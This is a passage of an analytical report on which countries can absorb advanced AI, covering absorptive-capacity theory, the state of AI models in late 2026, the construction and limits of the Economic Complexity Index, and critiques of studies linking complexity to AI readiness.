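# Which Countries Can Absorb Advanced AI, and What That Means for the Global Balance of Power

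## What it means for a country to absorb AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a general-purpose technology. Like electricity, it is useful in most sectors of an economy and leads to further inventions in them. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems. Firms, ministries and armies nearly everywhere else will use what those companies make, and some will benefit more than others. Absorption means turning AI that is already in use into more output or military capability.

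Absorbing a technology is different from inventing it, and may matter more for a country's standing. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes that case from the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In the Good Authority podcast episode *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he argues that leadership depends less on breakthrough inventions than on diffusion, the spread of a technology across an economy. Similarly, according to *AI's Economic Winners* from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, a country that lags in AI research could still deploy the technology quickly and grow from it if it has electricity, internet connections, good data, competitive firms and a supportive government.

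### From access to national power

Access means being able to obtain an AI model, or the computing power to run one. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from its parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Their developers usually keep the parameters private and sell use of the model over the internet, so foreign customers can use it only as long as the seller is willing. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic judged that its new Mythos model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and gave a preview to a group of organisations that would use it to improve their defences.

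The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights"), so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it, and nobody abroad can switch it off. Open source, as usually defined, also requires an account of the training data, and none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with one. A country that downloads such a model can use and adjust it but could not rebuild it. Some open models are small enough to run on a phone with no signal, like the one farmers in East Africa use to diagnose sick cassava plants, but the strongest need a data centre. A few countries hold most of the world's compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models, so access to it depends partly on foreign policy.

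Adoption means people, firms or armed forces starting to use AI, whatever the results. Access does not automatically lead to it. A government could buy several thousand advanced chips, put them in a new data centre, and then find that few local firms employ anyone who could connect a model to their accounts or production lines. The chips would sit idle, or foreign companies would rent them. A clear-cut example of this is hard to name. G42, Microsoft and OpenAI have a very large data centre under construction in the United Arab Emirates, but the country has also promoted digital training for students and workers, and its people are among the world's heaviest users of AI. Europe has a milder form of the problem. In a European Central Bank survey of more than five thousand firms in late 2025, firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the barrier to wider use. Only 7 percent used AI significantly,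 though most could have bought the same subscriptions as an American competitor.

In the United States, the break comes one step later, between adoption and absorption. In March 2026, after Americans had been using chatbots for more than three years, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said the effects of generative AI had not really begun to show. Productivity had been growing well, but Powell said the improvement began four or five years earlier and suggested it might come from savings firms had made during the pandemic. This is weak evidence that AI had no effect, because a gain of a few tenths of a percent would be hard to detect in figures that statisticians often revise. The models available in March were also a good deal weaker than today's.

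Estimates of AI's eventual effect on productivity differ widely, even for the country with the best access. In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used estimates of how many tasks AI affects and how much it improves each one to put the gain at no more than 0.66 percent of total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Anthropic, extrapolating from the use of its own models in late 2025, estimated a gain of 1.8 percentage points in annual labour productivity growth for a decade. The two figures measure somewhat different things, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI, but the difference in definitions cannot account for a gap that wide.

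Absorbing AI probably consists largely of mundane changes inside firms. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) lists what has to change before AI complements workers: tasks, workflows, roles, incentives, training, and the rules about who is responsible for what. These changes take money and management time, and CFR points out that some firms put them off because the technology keeps changing.

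The last step, from economic gains to national power, does not reliably follow either. A state can grow richer from AI and choose not to arm, or remain dependent on a rival for some input it cannot make. Other states will have influence without absorbing much AI, because they control something the industry needs. China's control of critical minerals gives Beijing leverage over Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market for advanced chips, regardless of what Chinese firms do with AI at home.

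### Absorptive capacity, from firms to countries

Absorptive capacity means the skills, organisation, equipment and institutions that make absorption possible. The term comes from business research, where Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) used it for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They noted that most innovation starts with borrowing. Firms differ in how well they borrow, they argued, because a firm needs prior related knowledge before it can use anything new.

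They based the argument on how individuals learn. People take in new material by linking it to what they already know. For example, students who first learned the programming language Pascal then learned LISP, another language, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. Learning therefore accumulates and works best close to what the learner already understands, so a person's expertise changes only gradually.

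Firms acquire much of this background as a by-product of other activities. A firm that does its own research and development (R&D) gets better at using other people's research, and a firm that runs its own factories is quicker to see what a new machine could do for it. Some firms also buy the background by sending staff on advanced technical courses. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm that fails to invest in a field early may lose the chance to develop a capability there.

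A firm's absorptive capacity is also more than the sum of its employees'. The person who comes across new knowledge has to get it to the department that can use it, which takes a shared vocabulary and some idea of who knows what. Where outside knowledge is hard to follow, firms rely on "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside developments and explain them to their colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a few gatekeepers would be enough, since those colleagues need a fair amount of background themselves.

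Their paper is about firms, though it mentions Japan as a country that had done well out of foreign knowledge. Criscuolo and Narula (2002), in *A novel approach to national technological accumulation and absorptive capacity*, applied the reasoning to countries. They proposed that a country's absorptive capacity does not change in a straight line as it closes the gap with the leaders, because learning accumulates while the knowledge still to be learned grows more complex. A country far behind learns mostly through trade and from foreign companies that invest there. Near the frontier, it has to create knowledge of its own and seek out the rest through investment abroad, joint ventures and alliances. Foster-McGregor and Mohnen (2023), in *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D*, reviewed the evidence on which countries benefit from research done elsewhere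 and identified education, a country's own R&D, and the removal of barriers to adopting technology as the main factors.

The idea of absorptive capacity loses something when it is applied to a country instead of a firm. A manager can order two departments to talk to each other, but a country has thousands of firms, some of them foreign-owned, and a bank that uses AI very well may do nothing for the farms around it. A single national score for absorptive capacity averages over these differences.

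For AI, a simple equation helps to show what the concept does. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) considers a country that builds no AI of its own, where firms import it by using a foreign model through a web page. Let A be how effective AI is in that country's economy and F how effective it is at the world frontier. Then A changes over time according to

dA/dt = ρ · T · (F − A)

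where ρ is the speed at which technology diffuses and T stands for absorptive capacity (or for trade openness or foreign investment, which the paper treats as alternatives). The further behind a country is, the faster it catches up, but a low T slows everything down.

The paper offers this as an extension but does not pursue it in depth. A little algebra shows that if the frontier grows at a steady proportional rate g, the ratio of A to F settles at ρT / (ρT + g), so the country never fully catches up. Differences in absorptive capacity can therefore matter much more when the frontier moves fast. Suppose one country has ρT equal to 0.5 a year and another has 2. With a slow frontier (g = 0.1), they settle at 83 and 95 percent of the frontier. With a fast one (g = 0.5), they settle at 50 and 80 percent.

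### The state of AI in December 2026

American developers lead the AI frontier, which is moving fast. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into its Epoch Capabilities Index, found that US developers had built every frontier model from 2023 to about the start of 2026. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index.

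Open-weight models are a few months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at a level Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until someone releases a better open model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in early November. Developers may also have stronger models that they have not released, which would make the true gap longer. The gap also varies by subject. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Even so, a country that could not buy American subscriptions could now run something close to the best AI of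 late summer, if it had the compute.

Much of the recent progress is in agents, models that operate software through many steps towards a goal that a person sets. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records, analyses scientific data, and installs and tests software without help. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, the model scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes a task, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes.

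METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts this length at about five hours at the start of the year. The next model in the same series reached about twelve hours, but the test had so few long tasks that the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

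Progress is slower on work that nobody can check automatically. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

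The companies that build the models run into the same difficulty. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths that OpenAI and Google see in internal use with those that benchmark scores imply, at an 80 percent success rate. The benchmark-based figures were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. These ratios are rough because Naam had to convert index scores into task lengths, but they are consistent with Hong's result. Even the organisations that know a model best get less out of it than its test results suggest.

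### Two expectations about who gains

One expectation, which follows fairly directly from Cohen and Levinthal, is that countries with deep productive know-how will gain most from AI. A country whose firms already make aircraft engines or medical instruments has engineers who can tell a good answer from a plausible one, suppliers who can act on it, and managers who have reorganised a factory before. Much of this know-how is tacit, meaning that people and organisations have it but find it hard to write down. Economists cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from trade. *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (2026), for instance, treats the products in which a country specialises as indirect evidence of what it can make. The best-known measure of this kind is the Economic Complexity Index (ECI), which is separate from the Epoch index with the same initials. If this expectation is right, countries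 with a high ECI should pull further ahead.

The other expectation is that AI itself will supply the know-how a country lacks, so that old advantages matter less. Earlier technologies came as machines and manuals that somebody had to understand. An AI model can explain the manual, in most languages, to a person who has never seen the machine, and an agent can do some of the work. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, every worker would have a private gatekeeper. The two expectations differ on whether the worker also needs enough background to follow the gatekeeper.

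In the equation, T changes slowly if it depends on know-how a country has built up in the past. If AI supplies the know-how, T rises as A rises, so a country that starts out badly placed gains little for a while and then gains quickly, as better AI makes it better at using AI.

The two expectations also imply different observable results. If existing know-how is decisive, output gains from AI should track the Economic Complexity Index (ECI) even among countries of similar income, and experienced workers should gain more than beginners from the same model. If AI supplies know-how, beginners should gain most, and the ECI should become a weaker predictor of gains as models improve. A strong link between the ECI and gains from AI in 2024 or 2025 data fits both accounts, because under the second the link would weaken only as models improve.

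## How economic complexity is measured

César Hidalgo and Ricardo Hausmann set out the method behind the ECI in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (2009). They compared a country to a bucket of Lego pieces and a product to a Lego model. From the models each child in a group can build, one can infer a good deal about the pieces in their buckets. The pieces stand for capabilities a country must have at home because it cannot import them, such as specific skills, infrastructure and regulation.

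### From export records to a score

The calculation starts with revealed comparative advantage (RCA), a product's share of a country's exports divided by its share of world exports:

RCA = (x_cp / x_c) / (x_p / x)

Here x_cp is country c's exports of product p, x_c is its total exports, x_p is the world's exports of the product and x is all world trade. Harvard Growth Lab's *Glossary* gives the example of soybeans, which made up 0.35 percent of world trade and 7.8 percent of Brazil's exports in 2010, so Brazil's RCA in soybeans was about 22. Because RCA compares shares, a small country can count as a specialist in a product that China exports in far larger amounts.

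Hidalgo and Hausmann turned the RCA values into a table with a row for each country and a column for each product. A cell holds 1 if the country's RCA in that product is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding up a row gives the country's diversity, the number of products it specialises in. Adding up a column gives the product's ubiquity, the number of countries that specialise in it.

Neither number measures know-how well by itself. In 2000, Malaysia and Pakistan each specialised in 104 products. On average, 18 countries specialised in each of Malaysia's products and 27.5 in each of Pakistan's, which suggests that Pakistan's were easier to make. Low ubiquity can mislead too, since few countries export a rare mineral simply because few have deposits of it. Hidalgo and Hausmann therefore used each number to correct the other by averaging back and forth. An imaginary world of three countries and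 three products shows how this works.

| | Chips | Cars | Cloth | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Country B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Country C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ubiquity | 1 | 2 | 3 | |

The calculation starts with the countries' diversities, which are 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Each product gets the average diversity of the countries that make it, which is 3 for chips, 2.5 for cars and 2 for cloth. Each country then gets the average of its products' values, which is 2.5 for A, 2.25 for B and 2 for C. Repeating both steps with these new country values gives 2.375, 2.3125 and 2.25.

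If the averaging continues indefinitely, all three countries approach the same value, 7/3, so the values can't rank them. But the differences between the countries stay in the same proportion as they shrink. A starts 1 ahead of B, and B starts 1 ahead of C. Both gaps fall to 0.25 after one round trip and to 0.0625 after two. The ECI is this pattern of differences, rescaled so that it no longer shrinks.

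Matrix algebra gives the pattern directly. It combines the two averages into one table, M̃, whose entry for countries c and c′ is

M̃_cc′ = (1/k_c) Σ_p M_cp M_c′p / k_p

where M is the table of ones and zeros, k_c is diversity and k_p is ubiquity. Each entry is a probability. Pick one of country c's products at random, then pick at random one of the countries that make it: M̃_cc′ is the chance of landing on c′. Starting from A, the chances of landing on A, B and C are 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18. Starting from B, they are 5/12, 5/12 and 2/12, and from C they are 1/3 each.

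An eigenvector of M̃ is a set of country scores that are all multiplied by the same number, the eigenvalue, in a round trip of averaging. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and its eigenvector gives every country the same score, so it does not distinguish between them. The ECI is the eigenvector for the second-largest eigenvalue. In the example, this eigenvalue is 1/4, the factor by which the gaps shrank, and the scores for A, B and C are proportional to 2, −1 and −4. For country A, a round trip gives (11 × 2 − 5 × 1 − 2 × 4) / 18 = 1/2, which is a quarter of 2. The index is reported after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives +1.22 for A, 0 for B and −1.22 for C.

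The Product Complexity Index (PCI) comes from the same procedure with countries and products swapped. Each product's score is proportional to the average score of the countries that make it, so chips get 2, cars 0.5 and cloth −1 before standardising. *Interpreting Economic Complexity* (Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym, 2017) proved that a country's ECI is likewise proportional to the average PCI of the products it specialises in.

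### Why the index is not a count of products

If each country's unstandardised score is multiplied by its diversity, the results sum to zero: 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−4) = 0. This is true of any table, so the ECI has to measure something other than the number of products a country makes. In the example, the countries happen to rank the same way on ECI and diversity. That changes if we add a country D that specialises in chips and cars but makes no cloth. D then scores +1.31 and A only +0.40. A makes everything that D makes, but it also makes cloth, which lowers its average.

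Mealy and colleagues showed that the ECI is mathematically the same as a standard method for sorting a network into two groups. It places countries with similar exports close together on a line, and its formula includes no measure of skill or difficulty. When they applied it to employment by industry in British local authorities, Tower Hamlets and the City of London ranked highest. Reinsurance and fund management were the most "complex" industries, while coal mining and weaving were near the bottom. When they applied it to occupations in American states, lawyers ranked at the top and machine operators at the bottom. High-scoring places were richer in both countries. Complexity rankings therefore depend on which places and activities the data cover, and manufacturing can rank among the least complex activities when the data cover regions of a rich country.

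This finding seemed to show that the method groups countries and products separately. Bottai, Di Iorio and Iori (2024) proved in *Reinterpreting Economic Complexity* that the two indices sort them into joint groups, so a country's score remains tied to a particular set of goods. Their proof does not establish that those goods take more know-how to make. Better evidence for that comes from Hidalgo and Hausmann, who found in American labour statistics that the products of diversified countries needed a wider range of occupations than those of less diversified countries.

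### Relatedness

Relatedness measures how close a product is to what a country already makes. It is calculated from the proximity between pairs of products, which is the number of countries that specialise in both divided by the number that specialise in the more common one. If 17 countries specialise in wine, 24 in grapes and 11 in both, the proximity of wine and grapes is 11/24, or 0.46. Dividing by the larger number keeps a product that only one or two countries make from looking close to everything else they export. A country's relatedness to a new product is the sum of that product's proximities to the products the country already makes, divided by the sum of its proximities to all other products.

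In the three-country example, the proximity is 1/2 between chips and cars, 2/3 between cars and cloth, and 1/3 between chips and cloth. Country C, which makes only cloth, has a relatedness of 0.57 to cars and 0.40 to chips, so cars are its easier next step.

When economists map real products this way, machinery and chemicals form a dense core with many neighbours, while raw materials sit at a sparse edge. A country that sews men's shirts has most of what it needs to make women's trousers but little of what it needs to make car parts. *The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2014) describes the difficulty of moving to distant products as a chicken-and-egg problem. People do not learn the skills of an industry that their country lacks, and nobody starts the industry without people who have those skills. Countries in the middle of the complexity ranking have the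 most room to diversify because they are near many products they do not yet make. The poorest countries are far from nearly every product, and the most complex already make most products.

The evidence for relatedness shows only a tendency. Hidalgo and Hausmann found that a country's diversity and the ubiquity of its exports in 1992 predicted the kind of products in which its RCA would rise from below 0.1 to at least 1 by 2000. Some countries move a long way, though usually over many years. Between 1970 and 1985, Thailand's ECI rose by one standard deviation, while Ghana, which expanded schooling faster, went on exporting cocoa, aluminium, fish and timber. Researchers disagree about how far a government should follow relatedness, because a country that only takes the next small step may get stuck. Chacua and Hartog (2026) suggest in *Complexity*, an overview of the field, that larger moves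 may need people and firms from elsewhere.

### The 2024 ranking and the record on growth

Chacua and Hartog give the ranking for 2024, which covers 146 countries.

| Five highest, from 1st down | Five lowest, from 146th up |
|---|---|
| Japan (1.69) | Chad (−3.52) |
| Switzerland (1.58) | Democratic Republic of the Congo (−3.13) |
| Taiwan (1.57) | Equatorial Guinea (−2.70) |
| South Korea (1.56) | Republic of the Congo (−2.49) |
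| Singapore (1.45) | Nigeria (−2.26) |

Photographic plates and film rank first in complexity. Machinery for making semiconductors, which better fits the common idea of a complex product, ranks second, and cocoa beans and tin ore rank lowest. A product's score depends on which countries export it, so a good with a shrinking market can still rank first if only highly complex countries specialise in it.

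The ECI tracks income closely. Among the 75 countries in the *Atlas* whose natural-resource exports were below a tenth of GDP, it accounted for 78 percent of the variation in income per person. It also helps predict growth. Hausmann and colleagues tested how well a country's ECI predicted its growth over the following ten years, using 301 observations from three decades (1978–1988, 1988–1998 and 1998–2008). Initial income and the growth of natural-resource exports alone explained 29 percent of the variation in growth, and adding the ECI raised this to 47 percent. With those two factors held constant, a country one standard deviation higher on the ECI grew 1.9 percentage points a year faster, enough to make it about a fifth richer after a decade than it would otherwise have been. Poor countries did not in general catch up with rich ones in these data, but they did catch up with rich ones of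 similar complexity. Of two countries with the same ECI, the one with half the other's income grew about 0.8 points a year faster.

*The Atlas of Economic Complexity* compares how well complexity, governance and schooling account for differences in economic growth. Between 1996 and 2008, the ECI and a companion measure of how many complex products lie within a country's reach together accounted for 18.3 percent of the variation in growth, while the World Bank's six governance indicators together accounted for 3 percent. Between 1978 and 2008, the two complexity measures accounted for 15 percent and schooling for 3 percent. The Atlas adds that governance may still matter a great deal, since good institutions may be part of what lets a country make complex products.

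The *Atlas* goes further and infers from complexity coming first that it drives growth, but something else, such as competent administration or rich neighbours, could raise exports of complex goods early and incomes later. Hidalgo and Hausmann found in their 2009 paper that the link holds when each country is compared only with itself over time, which rules out fixed traits like geography but not causes that change. The 47 percent also does not measure forecasting skill, because the regression includes resource exports during the decade it explains, which a forecaster in 1998 could not have known.

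Real forecasts are a harder test. In 2011, Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues called their method ten times more accurate than the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index at predicting a decade of growth. Their 2011 forecast to 2020 ranked China, India and Thailand highest for growth in income per person, followed by Belarus, Moldova, Zimbabwe and Ukraine, with Mexico tenth. China and India did grow fast, but Mexico and Ukraine finished 2020 about as rich per person as they had been in 2010. Export data could not have predicted the war that began in Ukraine in 2014 or the pandemic, but such shocks do much to determine growth over ten years. The Harvard Gazette reports that the newest projections, which run to 2034, put Vietnam and China in front because both economies are more complex than their incomes would suggest.

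### A rival formula and a software version

In 2012 Andrea Tacchella and colleagues proposed a different algorithm, Fitness. A country's fitness is the sum of the complexity of its products, where the ECI takes an average. A product's complexity depends mainly on its weakest exporter:

F_c = Σ_p M_cp Q_p and Q_p = 1 / Σ_c (M_cp / F_c)

with F for fitness and Q for complexity, and a rescaling after each round. Suppose the countries that make cloth have fitness 3, 2 and 1. Averaging would give cloth a value of 2. Fitness gives it 1 / (1/3 + 1/2 + 1), or 0.55, on the reasoning that anything the weakest country can make cannot be very hard. A rich country that exports crude oil therefore does nothing to make oil look sophisticated.

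The two methods can rank countries differently from the same table. In the four-country example, the ECI ranks D above A. Fitness must rank A above D, because A makes everything D makes plus cloth, and each extra product adds to the sum. That ranking seems more natural in this example, but summing also favours large economies, which tend to make a little of everything. Chacua and Hartog think the best measure depends on the data and the question.

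A different response is to keep the formula and change the data. In *The Software Complexity of Nations*, Juhász, Wachs and colleagues (2024) used data from GitHub, the main website where programmers share code. They counted the developers in each of 163 countries who uploaded code in each of 150 programming languages from 2020 to 2023, using internet addresses to locate them. They then grouped these into 59 bundles of languages that programmers often use together, such as HTML, CSS and JavaScript for websites. These bundles replaced products in the formula.

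The software index partly overlaps with the trade index. Across 93 countries, with population and natural resources held constant, software complexity explained 65 percent of the variation in income per person, trade complexity explained 69 percent, and the two together explained 75 percent. Relatedness also predicted specialisation in software. A country one standard deviation more related to a bundle than average was 7.2 percentage points more likely to start specialising in it, against a base rate of 5 to 6 percent. That estimate rests on only 42 cases of entry, and the simplest regression implies an effect closer to 2.6 points. Neither index predicted growth between 2020 and 2023. Juhász and colleagues had expected this because recovery from the pandemic dominated those years, but the software index has not yet been shown to predict growth.

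The data have obvious gaps. Companies keep most of their code private, and some countries' programmers use other sites.

### Hard cases

Australia is the ninth richest per person of the 145 countries ranked by Harvard's Growth Lab, but only 74th in complexity, Food & Drink Business reports. It mostly exports ores, fuels and farm products. It rose from 105th early in 2026, mainly because the Growth Lab changed its calculation, according to AMGC, an Australian manufacturing body. The old method scored each industry 1 or 0, depending on whether it passed a threshold. The new method gives a graded score between 0 and 1, so an industry just below the old threshold now gets partial credit. Because a change in method can move a country this far with little change in its exports, the ranking is a weak basis for comparing countries in the middle of the list.

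Australia ranks much higher on complexity measures based on research and software than on those based on trade. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it as 4th on an index built from research papers and 75th on a trade index that uses a different dataset from Harvard's. In software, it ranked second in 2020, behind Germany. Norway, another rich exporter of raw materials, ranked 13th in software that year, while its trade score of 0.70 was lower than Thailand's 0.90.

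Part of the trouble is that customs data record what a country exports, regardless of how it was produced. Oil from beneath the North Sea and oil from an easy field on land fall under the same code, and crude's complexity is the average score of all the countries that export it. Mining companies in Western Australia have absorbed a new technology, running driverless trucks for more than a decade, but the index counts only the iron ore they export.

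Services are a bigger gap, because they do not pass through customs. The best data available to the *Atlas* divided service exports into 12 categories, one of which combined accounting, engineering, law and management consulting. An index built from these categories alone did not predict growth, and adding them to goods changed little, so Hausmann and colleagues left services out. These weak results may reflect the coarse categories more than the services themselves. *The Impact of Services on Economic Complexity* (2016), by Stojkoski, Utkovski and Kocarev, presents sophisticated services as a route to growth in their own right. Countries like Britain and India export a great deal of finance or software, so an index of goods misses most of the skilled work they sell abroad. The OEC, a trade-data site that Hidalgo helped to create, now combines exports, patents and research papers in its growth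 forecasts.

Goods assembled from imported parts produce the opposite error, because trade records attribute the whole product to the exporting country even if its workers only put it together. In the 2020 trade scores that Juhász and colleagues list, Hungary (1.42) is ahead of France (1.36), and Mexico (1.14) is ahead of Canada (0.92) and Denmark (0.98). Hungary and Mexico have large, mostly foreign-owned car industries. Their workers do learn from the factories, but much of the design and engineering happens in Germany, Japan or the United States. The Dominican Republic may be going the same way. Its free-trade zones exported $8.6 billion of goods in 2024, nearly a third of it medical devices, and The Rio Times credits the zones with the country's rising complexity. How much of the know-how behind these exports is Dominican depends on what the zones import, which the index does not take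 into account.

### From making complex goods to absorbing AI

The growth evidence comes from the decades before generative AI, and it concerns countries that moved into more complex products. Applying it to AI requires several more assumptions, any of which could be wrong.

Measuring economic complexity from exports assumes that the know-how behind them is held by people in the country who could use it for something else. Foreign-owned assembly weakens this assumption. Know-how can also exist without appearing in goods exports, as the high software and research scores of Australia and Norway show.

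The kind of know-how also matters. Running a precision-engineering plant teaches people to test, measure and reorganise work, which ought to help with any new technology. But much current AI use is in writing, programming and office work, for which an economy of banks and consultancies may be better prepared than one of machine-tool makers. Software complexity seems a more relevant measure, but it is not a sure guide either. The United Arab Emirates ranked 87th on it in 2020, though its people are among the heaviest users of AI.

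The know-how also has to spread beyond the exporters. Most workers in most countries are in shops, hospitals, schools, construction and government, none of which appear in the trade data. Japan's top ranking is therefore good evidence that its manufacturers have this know-how, but much weaker evidence that its hospitals do.

The index must also provide information that income does not. Most rich countries have complex economies, and they can also pay for data centres, fast internet and AI subscriptions. Unless a study compares countries of similar income, wealth could entirely explain a correlation between complexity and AI preparedness or AI-related exports.

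Finally, tacit know-how must remain something a country cannot get from AI. If AI can supply it, C's step from cloth to cars, or even to chips, is shorter than the historical data imply.

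## Studies that set complexity against AI readiness and AI exports

Only one study directly tests whether complex economies are better prepared for AI. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025), a World Bank working paper, compares countries' economic complexity with their scores on the AI Preparedness Index (AIPI), which the International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses to rate readiness to adopt AI.

The AIPI covers 174 countries as of 2023 and runs from 0 to 1. It is the sum of four parts, each worth up to 0.25: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Each part is the average of several indicators that the IMF has put on a common scale. The indicators include internet access, science and engineering education, research spending, and how easily a country's laws adapt.

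To measure complexity, Mandon combined the trade ECI with a version built from research papers, leaving out a patent version that covers only 90 countries. Mandon combined the two using principal component analysis, which replaces several variables with the one weighted sum that keeps as much of their variation as possible. Mandon reports that this sum keeps more than half of the variation, but that is no evidence that the trade and research scores measure the same thing, because the best such sum of any two variables keeps at least half. The scores clearly measure different things for Australia, which ranks far higher on research than on trade.

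### Complexity and preparedness

The statistical model has a single explanatory variable:

AIPI_i = α + β · ECI_i + ε_i

Here i is a country, α and β define a straight line, and ε is the country's distance from that line. R² is the share of the variation in the AIPI that the line accounts for.

| Countries compared | Number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All, each counted equally | 125 | 0.79 |
| All, weighted by population | 125 | 0.70 |
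| Middle-income, weighted | 69 | 0.45 |
| Low- and lower-middle-income, weighted | 43 | 0.70 |

Mandon attributes the R² of 0.45 to policy mattering more in middle-income countries, where some governments can afford ambitious digital policies that poorer governments cannot. Dropping the richest and poorest countries also narrows the range of both variables, which lowers R² even if the underlying relationship stays the same. India's weight is about a hundred times Rwanda's, so a few large countries largely determine the fitted line in the smaller groups.

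Mandon then looked for "overperformers", countries that lie above the line and also score at least as well as is typical for their income group. The ten rich ones are Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland and Norway. The upper-middle-income ones are China, Malaysia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Albania and Costa Rica. The lower-middle-income ones are India, Viet Nam, Sri Lanka, Morocco, Tunisia and Ghana, and the only low-income one is Rwanda. The United States and Switzerland score about as well as their complexity predicts. Brazil, Mexico, Türkiye, Kenya and the Philippines score worse.

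Mandon credits these results largely to good policy, but the paper's evidence for this is weak. A country can also lie above the line because the ECI underrates it, which is likely for Australia, Norway and Kazakhstan, all big exporters of raw materials. Some of the policies came too late to explain the 2023 scores. The paper's account of Malaysia includes ethics guidelines from September 2024 and an AI office from that December, and its account of Kazakhstan rests on a plan for 2024 to 2029. Mandon treats regulation as a leading driver because it makes up 30 percent of the poorer overperformers' scores, compared with 25 percent under an even split, but that share is little evidence of what raised the scores.

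### What the 0.79 leaves out

The larger problem is income, which the model omits and which could lie behind both scores. Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. With income held constant, the correlation between preparedness (P) and complexity (C) becomes

r_PC·Y = (r_PC − r_PY · r_CY) / √((1 − r_PY²)(1 − r_CY²))

where Y is income and each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. Mandon's r_PC is 0.89. In the *Atlas of Economic Complexity*, complexity and income shared 78 percent of their variation in countries that export few natural resources. Suppose income accounts for 78 percent of the variation in preparedness as well. The formula then gives 0.5, and adding complexity to a model that already includes income would raise R² from 0.78 to about 0.84. If income accounted for 88 percent of the variation in each, adding complexity would raise it by less than a tenth of a point.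 Both cases are hypothetical, but either is consistent with the 0.79 that Mandon found.

Mandon also tested 67 historical, political and economic indicators as predictors of the AIPI before turning to complexity. Life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960 were all positive predictors. These early conditions could easily have produced both complex exports and good AI scores.

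The AIPI also measures inputs, so a country gets credit for broadband, graduates and laws whether or not anyone there uses AI. The United Arab Emirates uses AI heavily but is not among the ten rich overperformers. The two measures also overlap somewhat, since research spending raises the AIPI and research papers count toward Mandon's complexity measure.

Mandon's regression supports only the claim that complex economies tend to have the things the IMF thinks AI adoption requires. This is weaker than Mandon's statement that economic sophistication "significantly enhances a country's capacity to adopt and integrate AI technologies".

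### Would a different readiness index help?

Using a different index would probably not change the result, because the available ones are so similar. *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, July 2026) compared five measures for about 149 countries: the AIPI, the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, a composite of figures from Stanford's AI Index, the United Nations' E-Government Development Index, and the number of broadband subscriptions. The Oxford index had a correlation of 0.86 with the AIPI and 0.89 with the UN index. A single component captured about 76 percent of the variation in all five. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a set of scores move together, was 0.93 out of 1.

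The paper takes this agreement as evidence of a common national AI capacity. But alpha measures only how closely the scores move together, and two of the five, broadband and e-government, are not about AI. General development would also make the scores move together.

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also looked at whether readiness goes with influence abroad, but they had only indirect measures of influence. Their main outcome was the UN's e-government index, for which they report an R² of about 0.82. They acknowledge that this index is also one of their five measures of readiness. Readiness correlated at about 0.65 with political stability, a more independent outcome. They had only limited data on the number of embassies.

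Comparisons over time, using roughly 495 observations from about 177 countries between 2019 and 2023, were less encouraging. Countries whose readiness rose did not see clear gains in these outcomes the following year, and adopting a first national AI strategy had no clear effect either. Four years is too short to rule out a slow effect, but there is little evidence that moving up a readiness ranking brings a government more influence.

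### Who exports the hardware

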